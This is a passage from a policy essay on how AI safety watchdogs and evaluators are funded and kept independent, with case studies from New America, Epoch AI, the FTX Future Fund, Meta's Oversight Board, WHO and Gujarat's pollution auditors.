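A body that only tests and publishes makes no decisions for others, so the democratic objection to it is much weaker. It may also be easier to protect in law. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", and he distinguished executive power from investigative and informative work. The boundary is still uncertain, since the dissenters' list of exposed agencies includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents and makes recommendations but cannot impose fines.

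Congress could reduce the uncertainty by placing an AI testing body in the legislative branch, beside the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. The president cannot dismiss the head of that office, who serves a 15-year term. A testing body there could not order companies to do anything, so it might depend on congressional subpoenas for access to models.

A recent case suggests that courts may take such a position into account. Shira Perlmutter runs the US Copyright Office, which is part of the Library of Congress. The White House dismissed her in May 2025, a day after her office released a report that questioned some legal defences for training AI on copyrighted work. The timing is suspicious, although the White House had dismissed the head of the library two days before Perlmutter. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has let her stay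 in office while she sues, without ruling on the merits.

Legislatures can also close bodies they created by cutting off their funding. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give it expert advice on science. After Republicans won both houses in the 1994 elections, they stopped funding the office, and it closed in 1995, although they never repealed the law that created it. An AI testing body in the same position would need funding several years in advance, and preferably supporters in both parties.

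The United States separates investigation from regulation in transport safety, and AI oversight could do the same. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes recommendations, and the transportation secretary, who has the power to act on them, must reply formally within 90 days. For AI, a protected body would publish what a model can do, and a regulator answerable to the president would have to explain how it intended to respond. The president could still allow the release of a dangerous model, but an official would first have to put the reasons in writing.

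## How funders influence nonprofits that study or monitor AI

A nonprofit can test an AI model and publish the results without permission from a president or a company's board, but it needs money to pay its staff. Most of that money comes from foundations, rich individuals and companies, because the public benefits from the nonprofit's reports but seldom buys them. These funders can decide whether the nonprofit still exists in two years, even though they usually cannot dismiss its director or rewrite its charter. Staff who know this may adjust their work without being asked.

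### From open demands to quiet selection

Funders have six main ways to influence a nonprofit, listed here from the most visible to the least.

| Mechanism | What happens | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct demand | A donor asks a nonprofit to drop a report or dismiss a critic | Emails, witnesses |
| Non-renewal | A grant ends and the donor does not offer another | Lower renewal rates for critical grantees than for others whose work was as good |
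| Restricted grant | The donor pays only for an agreed purpose | Grant agreements, and subjects for which nobody could find money |
| Contract terms | The funder controls data or what the nonprofit may publish | The contract |
| Self-censorship | Staff avoid a subject because a funder might object | Drafts, minutes, interviews with former staff |
| Selection | Donors back groups that already agree with them | A comparison of the groups they funded with those they rejected |

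Funders who act on what a grantee has said usually do so in private. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which advises the investor Jaan Tallinn and other donors, did so openly in October 2026, when it withdrew a grant recommendation for John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, over public statements it found objectionable, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Because SFF acted openly, people can debate whether it was right, but they have much less to examine when a donor lets a grant lapse.

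Restricted grants influence a group's work even when the group and its funders never disagree. Suppose a group has $2 million a year, and donors have restricted $1.8 million of it to testing whether AI models can hack. If its director wants to investigate how AI companies lobby, the money has to come from the remaining $200,000, which also pays the rent. The investigation probably won't happen, even though nobody has forbidden it.

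Self-censorship is harder to document because it consists of work that organisations chose not to do. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026) recalls strategy meetings at which organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. Coefficient, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety. Lewars, who advises rich donors, says he has a conflict of interest because he would benefit if they spread their money around. His account is still useful because people rarely admit to such conversations, but it is not clear evidence of self-censorship, since a group may ask what a funder thinks simply to get good advice.

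Vague rules can also encourage caution. The organisation that runs SFF's grant rounds says it does not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI. This aim is reasonable, but a watchdog with an angry report about a company might wonder whether the rule covers that report.

Donors can also shape a field by choosing whom to fund, which is hard to detect because it doesn't require interfering with any grantee's work. If a donor funds only groups that prefer voluntary standards to new laws, every grantee can say what it believes, and the field will still appear to agree with the donor. The best evidence would be a list of the groups the donor turned down. A small fund called grantmaking.ai, for example, received 581 applications in 2026 and funded 33 projects. But Coefficient and several other large funders find most of their grantees themselves,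 so a list of rejected applicants would leave out many of the groups they passed over.

Researchers could study what happens when a large donor enters or leaves a field. If existing groups keep their views while new groups with different views appear, the donor probably changed the field by choosing which groups to fund. If existing groups change their views soon after taking the money, self-censorship or persuasion is more likely. Funders could also choose between borderline applicants at random, which would let researchers compare similar applicants with and without funding.

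### New America and Google

Barry Lynn ran the Open Markets team at New America, a Washington think tank, and argued that companies such as Google had become too powerful. Google and the family foundation of Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, had given New America a total of $21 million, according to The Intercept (2017).

In June 2017 the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for favouring its own shopping service, and Open Markets published a short statement applauding the fine. The New York Times later reported that Schmidt had complained to New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter. The statement disappeared from the think tank's website and returned a few hours later, according to the Benton Institute's *Google Critic Ousted From New America*. Within days Slaughter told Lynn that his team would have to leave, and she dismissed him on 30 August, the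 day the Times story appeared.

Slaughter (2017), in *New America's Response to the New York Times*, called the implication that Google had lobbied for this "absolutely false". She said that Google had known Open Markets' position for years and that Lynn had repeatedly refused to work openly and collegially. Farrell, in *A liberal think tank has just pushed out an employee*, notes that Schmidt also denied that his displeasure played any part. Lynn, however, wrote in emails that Slaughter had told him in June that Google's reaction was the reason, which she denied in her reply.

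A critic quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* found Slaughter's explanation hard to follow. The critic argued that she could have dismissed Lynn and kept the team if he was the problem, or let the whole programme leave on good terms if it was. Slaughter says she spent two months trying to arrange a friendly separation and failed.

An email Slaughter sent a year before the dismissal is better evidence than either account of it. In June 2016, Open Markets held a conference on monopolies, with Senator Elizabeth Warren as the main speaker. Slaughter, who was about to meet Google's chief lobbyist, complained that Lynn had not warned his colleagues or Google about the conference. "Just THINK about how you are imperilling funding for others," she wrote, adding that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google.

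She could have written that without any threat from Google. The published record is therefore only weak evidence that Google demanded Lynn's removal, but it is strong evidence that New America's head treated criticism of a donor as a risk to her other staff. In September, 25 current and former New America fellows wrote to the board to ask about Google's role, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Do-Not-Think Tank*.

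### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI never had a public dispute of this kind with a donor. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other large companies formed it in 2016 to develop good practice with researchers and civil society groups, and provided much of its early funding. By 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them nonprofits.

Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned that October after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, it wrote that civil society's role in the partnership was shrinking. The organisation had not found that the partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition and had concluded that the partnership would never support one.

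Terah Lyons, director of the Partnership on AI, told VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes time and that the group had run programmes for only two years (*Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*, 2020). She said the group decided case by case whether taking a position would be useful. It had published educational material on facial recognition, which Amazon and Microsoft both sold, but no view on whether anyone should use it.

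Commercial influence is a plausible explanation for the partnership's silence on facial recognition, but so is its membership. It sought consensus between companies that sold the technology and rights groups that wanted to ban it, and they were unlikely to agree regardless of who funded the partnership. It had taken some positions on other issues, such as opposing the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial. No evidence has emerged that a company told it to stay neutral on facial recognition.

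The partnership was a forum rather than a watchdog, so Access Now's departure is not an override. It is closer to capture, but it also shows how selection can happen through departures instead of grants. When the members who most want a ban leave, those who stay find it easier to agree, even though the companies have done nothing to push anyone out.

### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Contract terms caused the trouble at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, most of which it kept unpublished so that developers could not train their models on the answers. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25 per cent of them. Earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent, according to Fortune (2025).

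Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support for FrontierMath only on the day of the o3 announcement. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the benchmark's problems and owned them. It could see the questions and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing as an independent check. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January post on LessWrong, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Some might have refused to help a company improve its models if they had.

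Epoch's explanations do not fully match. Tamay Besiroglu, then its associate director, replied to the post that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing its funder and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later said that the contract had allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. Both statements can be true if Epoch could mention a company but not name it. In that case, the contract explains the public silence, but Epoch was responsible for not telling every contributor everything the contract allowed.

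OpenAI had also promised not to train models on the problems, but only verbally. Critics pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without breaking that promise, by using the problems to compare experimental models and keeping the one that scored best. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI did this.

OpenAI does not seem to have controlled Epoch's findings. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and published a score of about 10 per cent, well below the figure OpenAI had announced. Differences in the model, the computing power and the set of problems may explain the gap, but an evaluator under OpenAI's control would have had good reason not to publish the lower score.

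An evaluator can lose the public's trust over a contract even if all its numbers are correct, and this arrangement damaged Epoch's credibility. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, conceded that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". He promised that Epoch would own its future benchmarks, offer companies equal access and name each benchmark's funders on release.

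### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

A nonprofit can also lose its funding without displeasing anyone. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to support work on long-term risks, including AI. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and by September it had committed about $160 million.

The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, as FTX ran out of customers' money, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Some groups had already hired people, expecting grants that they would not now receive.

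FTX's creditors could also try to recover grants that nonprofits had already received. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, said it would return a $1.25 million grant. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, eventually agreed to repay almost $27 million.

FTX's collapse hurt its grantees as much as if a donor had objected to their work, though none had. It also made them more dependent on the main remaining funder, Open Philanthropy, which invited applications from people who had lost FTX money but paused most of its own new commitments in the same field. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from a Facebook fortune, and the share price of Facebook's parent company fell by almost two-thirds that year. Having two donors protects a nonprofit less than it seems to when both made their fortunes in technology and can lose them at the same time.

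### What the funding research measures

Individual cases cannot show how common influence is. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) tried to measure how many academics depend on technology companies by examining the funding of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the professors whose funding could be traced, 52 per cent had received money directly from large technology companies, and 84 per cent had received support from them at some stage of their career, such as a doctoral fellowship. Among professors who had written about ethics or fairness, 58 per cent had received direct funding.

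The study measured professors' exposure to company money but did not test whether funded professors criticised companies less often than others. The Abdallas could trace the funding of only a little over half the professors, and those who publish their funding may differ from those who don't. Their comparison of the technology companies' methods with the tobacco industry's is a reason to investigate further, but it does not measure bias.

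Researchers have measured the effect of funding on findings in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence. Manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 in 100 independent studies reported that a product worked, about 64 in 100 sponsored studies would do so.

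The sponsored studies scored no worse on standard quality checks. Sponsors can influence results in ways that those checks miss, for example by choosing a weak competing treatment or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. Heres and colleagues (2006) reviewed trials that compared antipsychotic drugs directly and found that 90 per cent of the company-funded trials favoured the sponsor's drug. Rival companies had tested some of the same drugs against each other, so those results could not all be right.

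Neither body of research measures influence on AI nonprofits. Professors have university salaries and often tenure, so they can lose a grant more safely than a watchdog with eight months of reserves. The drug studies are a good comparison when a company pays for a test of its own product, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath, but they are a poor guide to foundations whose donors made their fortunes elsewhere. AI research also lacks a large set of similar studies with different funders, so the size of any bias can't be estimated reliably.

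### One funder with most of the money

Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, estimates how much each large donor gives to AI safety. The table groups these estimates, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 72% | $1 billion | 54% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 11% | $200 million | 11% |
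| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250 million | 13% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 6% | $64 million | 3% |
| All others listed | $62 million | 11% | $338 million | 18% |

These shares are rough. The table omits governments and most companies, and it counts some money twice because one funder gave it to another. Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. If a fifth of that went to subjects other than AI, the other funders in the table would together spend slightly more on AI than Coefficient. For 2025, counting only Coefficient's main AI fund would lower its share to about 67 per cent.

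Funding looks more concentrated when you count donors instead of grantmaking organisations. Coefficient's largest source of money is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz also provides 46 per cent of the money SFF recommended in its main 2026 round and is one of the donors to a new fund called Lightcone Commons. A group that Coefficient turns down may therefore apply to another funder that relies partly on the same donor.

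Few people decide where the money goes. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, estimates that a new employee would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Senior grantmakers also move between funders. The OpenAI Foundation has hired one from Coefficient and another from Schmidt Sciences, so the people who direct a new foundation's money may hold much the same opinions as those at existing funders.

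Lewars thinks the number of funders matters less than whether another funder could replace the largest one. In his experience, many grantees would have no one else to turn to if their main funder left. Coefficient Giving seems aware of the problem. It says many of its best grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source, and it has sometimes offered to match what they raise from others.

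### Grants that depend on AI shares

The newest large donors are the AI companies' shareholders. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, pledged to give away $1 billion within a year, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*. The money is for health research and addressing AI's effects on jobs, children and society. The nonprofit granted only $7.6 million in 2024.

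Manifund reports that the OpenAI Foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million by the end of September. Its programme on AI resilience, which includes model safety, is the most likely to support groups that monitor AI companies. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the programme. In June the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants under the programme, but by 1 November it had not published a list of recipients, so outsiders could not check whether any of OpenAI's critics were among them.

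Anthropic's founders may eventually have more to give. They have pledged 80 per cent of their shares to charity, a stake worth about $112 billion at the offer price. American law generally requires private foundations to give away at least 5 per cent of their assets each year. At that rate, the founders would give $5.6 billion a year, three times what all the funders in the table expect to give in 2026, though much of it would go to causes other than AI.

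Many of Anthropic's employees have pledged shares too. Estimates of the total from AI companies vary widely. Lewars writes of a potential windfall of more than $37 billion, while Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cites an estimate of $370 billion in new charitable assets. Anthropic has also committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows inside nonprofits. The Next Web points out that founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate budgets all depend on the same few companies.

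This creates a conflict of interest even if no donor interferes. Suppose a watchdog discovers that a safeguard in one of Anthropic's models does not work, and publishing this would lower the share price by 2 per cent. The founders' pledges would then be worth about $2.2 billion less, which is more than the funders in the table expect to give to AI safety in all of 2026. The watchdog's director might worry about next year's grant, and even a completely selfless director might worry about the malaria nets that the lost money would have bought.

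The selfless reason for staying silent about a fault is arguably harder to resist because it does not feel like corruption. It is a poor reason, since buyers and investors would probably discover the fault eventually and someone might get hurt in the meantime, but the people deciding whether to publish would have to remember that each time. The sums are similar for the OpenAI Foundation. A 1 per cent fall in the value of its $130 billion stake would cost it more than its entire pledge for the year.

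If a serious accident made investors lose confidence in AI companies, donors whose wealth is in those companies' shares would have less to give just when outside investigators were needed most. Much of the field would have to cut staff at once, as FTX's grantees did.

Donors' investments could also lead a watchdog to scrutinize some companies more than others. A watchdog whose donors hold Anthropic shares can investigate OpenAI without putting the value of those shares at risk, and might increase it. Even if every report were accurate, the choice of targets could protect one company. Readers would notice only by comparing the number of reports on each company with the seriousness of its problems.

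Donors had links with Anthropic before its public listing. When Anthropic announced its first investment round in May 2021, it named Tallinn, Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic, among the investors. Funders connected with those four provided about 85 per cent of the money in Manifund's estimates for 2025. The four investors may have sold or given away their shares since, and Moskovitz has reportedly moved his into a nonprofit vehicle. Their investments make it hard to find large donors with no connection to AI companies, though they do not prove influence over any grant.

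To limit this conflict of interest, Coefficient said in October 2026 that when it and Good Ventures invest in AI companies, they will by default donate the shares to a malaria charity, so that their AI policy grants do not depend on those companies' success. The policy removes a direct financial interest, but it does not affect the investments of a grantee's other donors.

### What concentrated donors made possible

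Much of this field would not exist without a few rich donors. Governments largely ignored extreme risks from AI before 2023, and most companies had no reason to fund criticism. Coefficient had been making grants on the subject since 2015. Some became awkward, including a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 that gave one of Coefficient's leaders a seat on OpenAI's board. But if researchers had waited for perfectly independent money, fewer people would probably have been ready to investigate the attack on Hugging Face in 2026. Redwood Research, which published one of the outside reports on that attack, has a Coefficient grant of more than $70 million over two years.

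Donors also fund work that could cost them money. Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round, yet his priorities for grants include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. If legislators adopted those measures, his AI investments might well lose value. His example counts against any simple theory that donors fund policy work to protect their investments. The choice of grantees remains a concern, because a donor who sincerely wants speed limits may still favour groups that want them too.

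Large grants can protect a nonprofit from pressure by companies and governments. A group with three years of general funding can refuse a contract that lets a developer delay the group's findings. It can also criticise a minister whose department awards research money. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, $25.6 million in general funding over three years. A group that relies on twenty small contracts may be able to offend any one client, but not several at once.

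Lewars wants more large funders, but he takes seriously the objection that when each donor can act alone, a harmful project needs the support of only the most optimistic one. If each funder had a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly backing such a project, its chance of being funded would rise from 10 per cent with one funder to 41 per cent with five independent funders. However, having more funders also makes a good project less likely to go unfunded. If each had a 50 per cent chance of mistakenly rejecting it, its chance of getting no money would fall from 50 per cent with one funder to 3 per cent with five.

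Real funders share information and hire from the same small pool of people, so adding four more would change both figures by less than this. The better choice also depends on the work. A badly run laboratory project could release something dangerous, whereas a bad watchdog report mainly harms reputations, and others can correct it. Monitoring groups therefore have more to gain from a variety of funders than risky technical projects do, especially if some of those funders own no shares in the companies the groups monitor.

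## Ways to fund watchdogs and auditors without making them dependent

A watchdog has little control over where its donors' fortunes came from, but it has more control over the terms on which it takes their money. Those terms determine how long it could keep working after a donor left. Nonprofits have seven common ways to make themselves harder to pressure, and each has a drawback.

| Method | What it protects against | What it costs |
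|---|---|---|
| Endowment | The loss of any donor | Many years' budget, up front |
| Reserves | The sudden loss of a grant | Money that does no work in the meantime |
| Cap on one donor's share | Reliance on a single donor | Gifts the group has to refuse |
| Unrestricted multi-year grants | Narrow instructions and annual renewals | The donor can't quickly stop paying for poor work |
| Pooled fund | A donor's anger at one grantee | One committee decides for everybody |
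| Refusing industry money | Payment by the companies under review | A smaller budget |
| Disclosure | Hidden interests | Little money, but some donors want to stay anonymous |

### Endowments and reserves

An endowment is a fund that a nonprofit invests and spends from. A group that spends $10 million a year and withdraws 4 per cent of its endowment annually needs $250 million, as much as Manifund expected the OpenAI Foundation to give to AI safety in all of 2026. With that endowment, no donor could threaten the group's budget. But a donor who thinks the next decade will decide how dangerous AI becomes has little reason to pay for the group's work in 2070.

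A fund that the group uses up over ten years is much cheaper. If its investments earn 4 per cent a year after inflation, about $81 million would pay for spending of $10 million a year over the decade.

The group also has to invest its endowment, and an ordinary fund that tracks the American stock market puts a large part of it into Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies that depend on AI. The group can exclude these companies, though this may lower its returns. The loss of accountability is harder to deal with, because donors can do nothing if an endowed group's work becomes poor.

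Reserves protect a group for months rather than decades. A group that gets 60 per cent of its income from one donor and holds nine months' spending in reserve has 15 months to replace that donor, because the reserve only has to cover the missing 60 per cent each month (9 ÷ 0.6 = 15). Keeping three months' spending aside to close down properly would reduce the 15 months to ten. Cutting spending by a fifth on the day the grant ends would instead extend them to 22. If the other donors left at the same time as the largest one, the group would have only nine months.

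Fifteen months is probably enough to apply to several funders and hear back, though not to build a new base of small donors. Doubling the reserve or reducing the donor's share to 30 per cent would double that time. For a group with a $10 million budget, a nine-month reserve is $7.5 million. Saving that much would take 15 years at 5 per cent of the budget a year, so most groups need a donor who is willing to fund a reserve.

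### Caps, long grants and pools

Suppose the same group receives $6 million from its main donor and $4 million from everyone else, then caps any one donor's share of its budget. A 50 per cent cap would limit the main donor to $4 million and cut the budget to $8 million. A 30 per cent cap would limit that donor to about $1.7 million and cut the budget to about $5.7 million. Groups with many donors would lose little or no money under a cap, but they need it least. Since one funder supplied most of the money for AI safety in 2025, a strict cap would mainly have made watchdogs smaller.

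American tax law contains a weak cap on reliance on a single donor. To count as a public charity, a nonprofit generally has to get at least a third of its support from the public, and a private donor's gifts count towards that third only up to 2 per cent of total support. A group can still pass this test if one donor supplies almost two-thirds of its income, so the test prevents little beyond complete dependence.

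An unrestricted three-year grant lets a group investigate whatever it thinks matters, but the pressure to please the donor returns in the third year. A donor can avoid this by deciding each year whether to extend the grant by another year, which gives the group at least two years' warning before funding ends. The drawback is that the donor can no longer stop funding quickly. If it gives $6 million a year and discovers that the work is bad, it still owes $12 million.

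In a pooled fund, several donors combine their money and a committee chooses the grantees. A donor who dislikes a report can't cut off the group that wrote it without leaving the whole pool. The evaluator METR received about $17 million in 2024 through a related arrangement, the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to support projects its staff have selected. But pools also concentrate decisions, so a group that could have applied to five donors separately has only one chance of a grant if all five join the same pool.

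### Refusing industry money and disclosing the rest

METR's policy has been to accept no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has used free model access and computing credits from them, which leaves it dependent on their goodwill. The American magazine Consumer Reports can buy the cars and washing machines it tests without telling the manufacturers. An AI evaluator can buy access to a public model in the same way, but not to an unreleased model or one without safeguards.

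*Signals in the Noise* identifies sustained funding from outside the industry as the most useful structural step towards independent monitoring of AI, and proposes starting with philanthropic money. The paper draws on 14 expert interviews, so this is informed opinion rather than a measured result. Funding from outside the industry is also scarcer than it looks, because many large donors own shares in AI companies.

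Writing in Just Security, a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board suggests that the whole industry contribute to a public interest fund, like the universal service funds that helped extend internet access, so that no watchdog depends on a single company. The fund would work best if contributions were compulsory, since a company could otherwise stop paying after a critical report. Companies would still share an interest in a low contribution rate and a timid committee running the fund, so who appoints the committee would matter as much as who pays.

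Disclosing funders is the cheapest protection, but it may do less than people expect. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. The result may not fully apply to watchdogs, which do different work and whose reputations depend on being right repeatedly. Still, it is a reason to treat a list of funders as a supplement to other protections.

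### What Meta's irrevocable trust secures

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-documented attempt by a technology company to fund a critic without controlling the money. The trust agreement, amended in December 2025 and available on the Oversight Board's (2026) website, shows which powers Meta gave up. Like Anthropic's, the trust is a Delaware purpose trust. The Oversight Board says Meta put in $130 million in 2019 and later added $150 million.

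Meta cannot take this money back, even by forcing the Board to close. If the trustees decide that the trust can no longer serve its purpose, whatever is left goes to organisations that protect free expression. The Board recruits its own members, and nobody can end a member's contract without the trustees' consent.

The trustees' positions are less secure than the funding. Meta appoints trustees for an initial term of two years and for three-year terms after that. It can require a trustee to resign, without giving a reason, during the last six months of any term and the first six months of each renewed term. The latest text appears to extend that first period to twelve months, which would let Meta dismiss a trustee at will for half of each renewed term.

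Apart from some insurance costs, Meta has no duty to add money to the trust. The trustees can recommend a top-up, which Meta may refuse "in its sole and absolute discretion". Meta must also consent to any change to the trust agreement or to the charter that defines the Board's jurisdiction. The trust exists to oversee content on online platforms, so the Board would probably need Meta's permission to examine other companies' AI models.

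Meta used this freedom in 2026. That spring, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cited unnamed sources who said that Meta had significantly reduced the Board's funding, planned further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might then stop paying. The Board's staff expected layoffs. In May, Meta agreed to add $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. In 2024 it had promised at least $30 million a year for three years, a rate at which $13 million would last about five months.

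Platformer reports that Meta made the cuts because it was automating its moderation and looking for savings to pay for AI infrastructure. The Board had rebuked Meta in April 2025 for hastily ending its American fact-checking programme, but nothing on the public record shows that Meta was punishing it. The episode is closer to the collapse of the FTX Future Fund, in that the watchdog lost money because its funder wanted or needed it for something else. But the Board's leaders now know that they must ask Meta for money again before 2029. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Carozza, the Board's co-chair, praised Meta's leadership and its continued support. He may well have meant it, but he was also in no position to criticise the Board's funder.

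Money in a trust does not guarantee work or influence either. Platformer's sources said that Meta had been referring fewer cases to the Oversight Board. The Board admits in its five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like". Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* reports that Meta has carried out 75 per cent of the Board's 300 or more recommendations. That rate is high, but it reveals little about how Meta handled the recommendations it most disliked. After the Board criticised Meta's rewritten hate speech rules, the company declined to commit to any substantive change, according to Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'*.

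An AI company could improve on this design at little extra cost. It could bind itself to a formula for top-ups, such as a fixed share of revenue for ten years, and let the trustees choose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do. Securing access through the trust deed would be harder, because the company could always find reasons to send fewer cases.

### What the World Health Organization's rules leave out

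The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, has almost 200 member states and still came to rely on one private donor. According to Daugirdas's *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, the Gates Foundation was the WHO's second-largest contributor by 2012, ahead of every country except the United States. The foundation earmarked nearly all of its contributions for projects it had chosen.

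WHO's members adopted the Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors in 2016, after developing countries led a campaign for it. Under the framework, WHO refuses to work with tobacco and arms companies and keeps a public register of the private organisations it deals with. It also turns down a company's money for any project if the company has a direct commercial interest in the outcome. A similar rule at Epoch AI would probably have prevented it from taking OpenAI's money for FrontierMath.

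The rules exclude unsuitable donors but don't limit how much of the budget a suitable donor may provide or earmark. WHO's members tried to address this separately by increasing their compulsory dues, which WHO can spend as it likes. The dues had shrunk to less than a fifth of WHO's budget, and in 2022 members agreed to raise them in stages to half of the core budget by around 2030. No country pays more than 22 per cent of the dues, but a capped contributor can still do serious damage. The United States, which owed that maximum, left in January 2026 without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025.

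AI watchdogs could immediately copy WHO's refusal of money from funders with a stake in its work, because doing so costs little and needs nobody's agreement, but they cannot copy its compulsory dues without a government to collect them. Most of them therefore have sensible reasons to trust their main funder and few ways to manage without it, as WHO did by 2012.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

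An auditor, unlike a watchdog, needs the company it examines to give it access. If the company also chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor can lose its next contract by reporting something unwelcome. The best evidence on how to fix this comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013).

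Gujarat required many industrial plants to have their pollution checked every year by a private auditor. Each plant hired its own, often for less than it would cost to take the measurements properly. Working with the state regulator, the researchers took 473 plants in two cities and moved a randomly chosen half of them to a new system for two years. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
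- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover real measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a sample of the readings without warning, which the paper calls back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. Independent measurements put the true figure at about 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were clustered just below the legal limit, a pattern that honest measurements would not have produced. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by roughly a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

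Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the problem was the incentives rather than the people. The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because nearly all of them were introduced together. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its regular audits.

### Which parts would work for AI

Central payment is the easiest part to copy. If six developers each needed a $5 million audit every year, and repeating a fifth of the work cost another $1 million per developer, the fund would need $36 million a year. A company with annual revenue of $70 billion would take in its $6 million share in about 45 minutes, so cost is not a good reason to let companies pay their auditors directly.

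Random assignment is harder because few organisations can evaluate the most capable models. With four qualified evaluators, a developer would have a one-in-four chance of drawing the same one the following year, and each evaluator would know it was likely to return soon. Conflicts of interest would also remove some evaluators from the draw. A lottery among four is still better than letting the developer choose, because the developer could not reward a lenient evaluator with next year's work.

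Back-checks are harder to interpret for AI models than for chimney emissions. Two competent engineers measuring the dust from a chimney should get similar readings, but two competent teams testing the same model can get quite different results, depending on how long they try and what tools they give the model. If only one team finds a dangerous ability, the other may be dishonest or merely less skilled. Back-checks would work best for narrow claims, such as whether a safeguard blocked a given set of requests on a given version of a model. Where nobody knows the right answer, paying evaluators for agreement could even do harm by discouraging them from reporting something that others had missed.

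The Gujarat reports also went to a regulator that could punish the plants, which probably would not have cut their pollution otherwise. The American AI centre has no such power, so an honest audit of an AI company would have to influence the company through publicity, customers and lawsuits.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described the first arrangement in October. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

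Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged information or details of how the models are built. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions, but METR can dispute them in public as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

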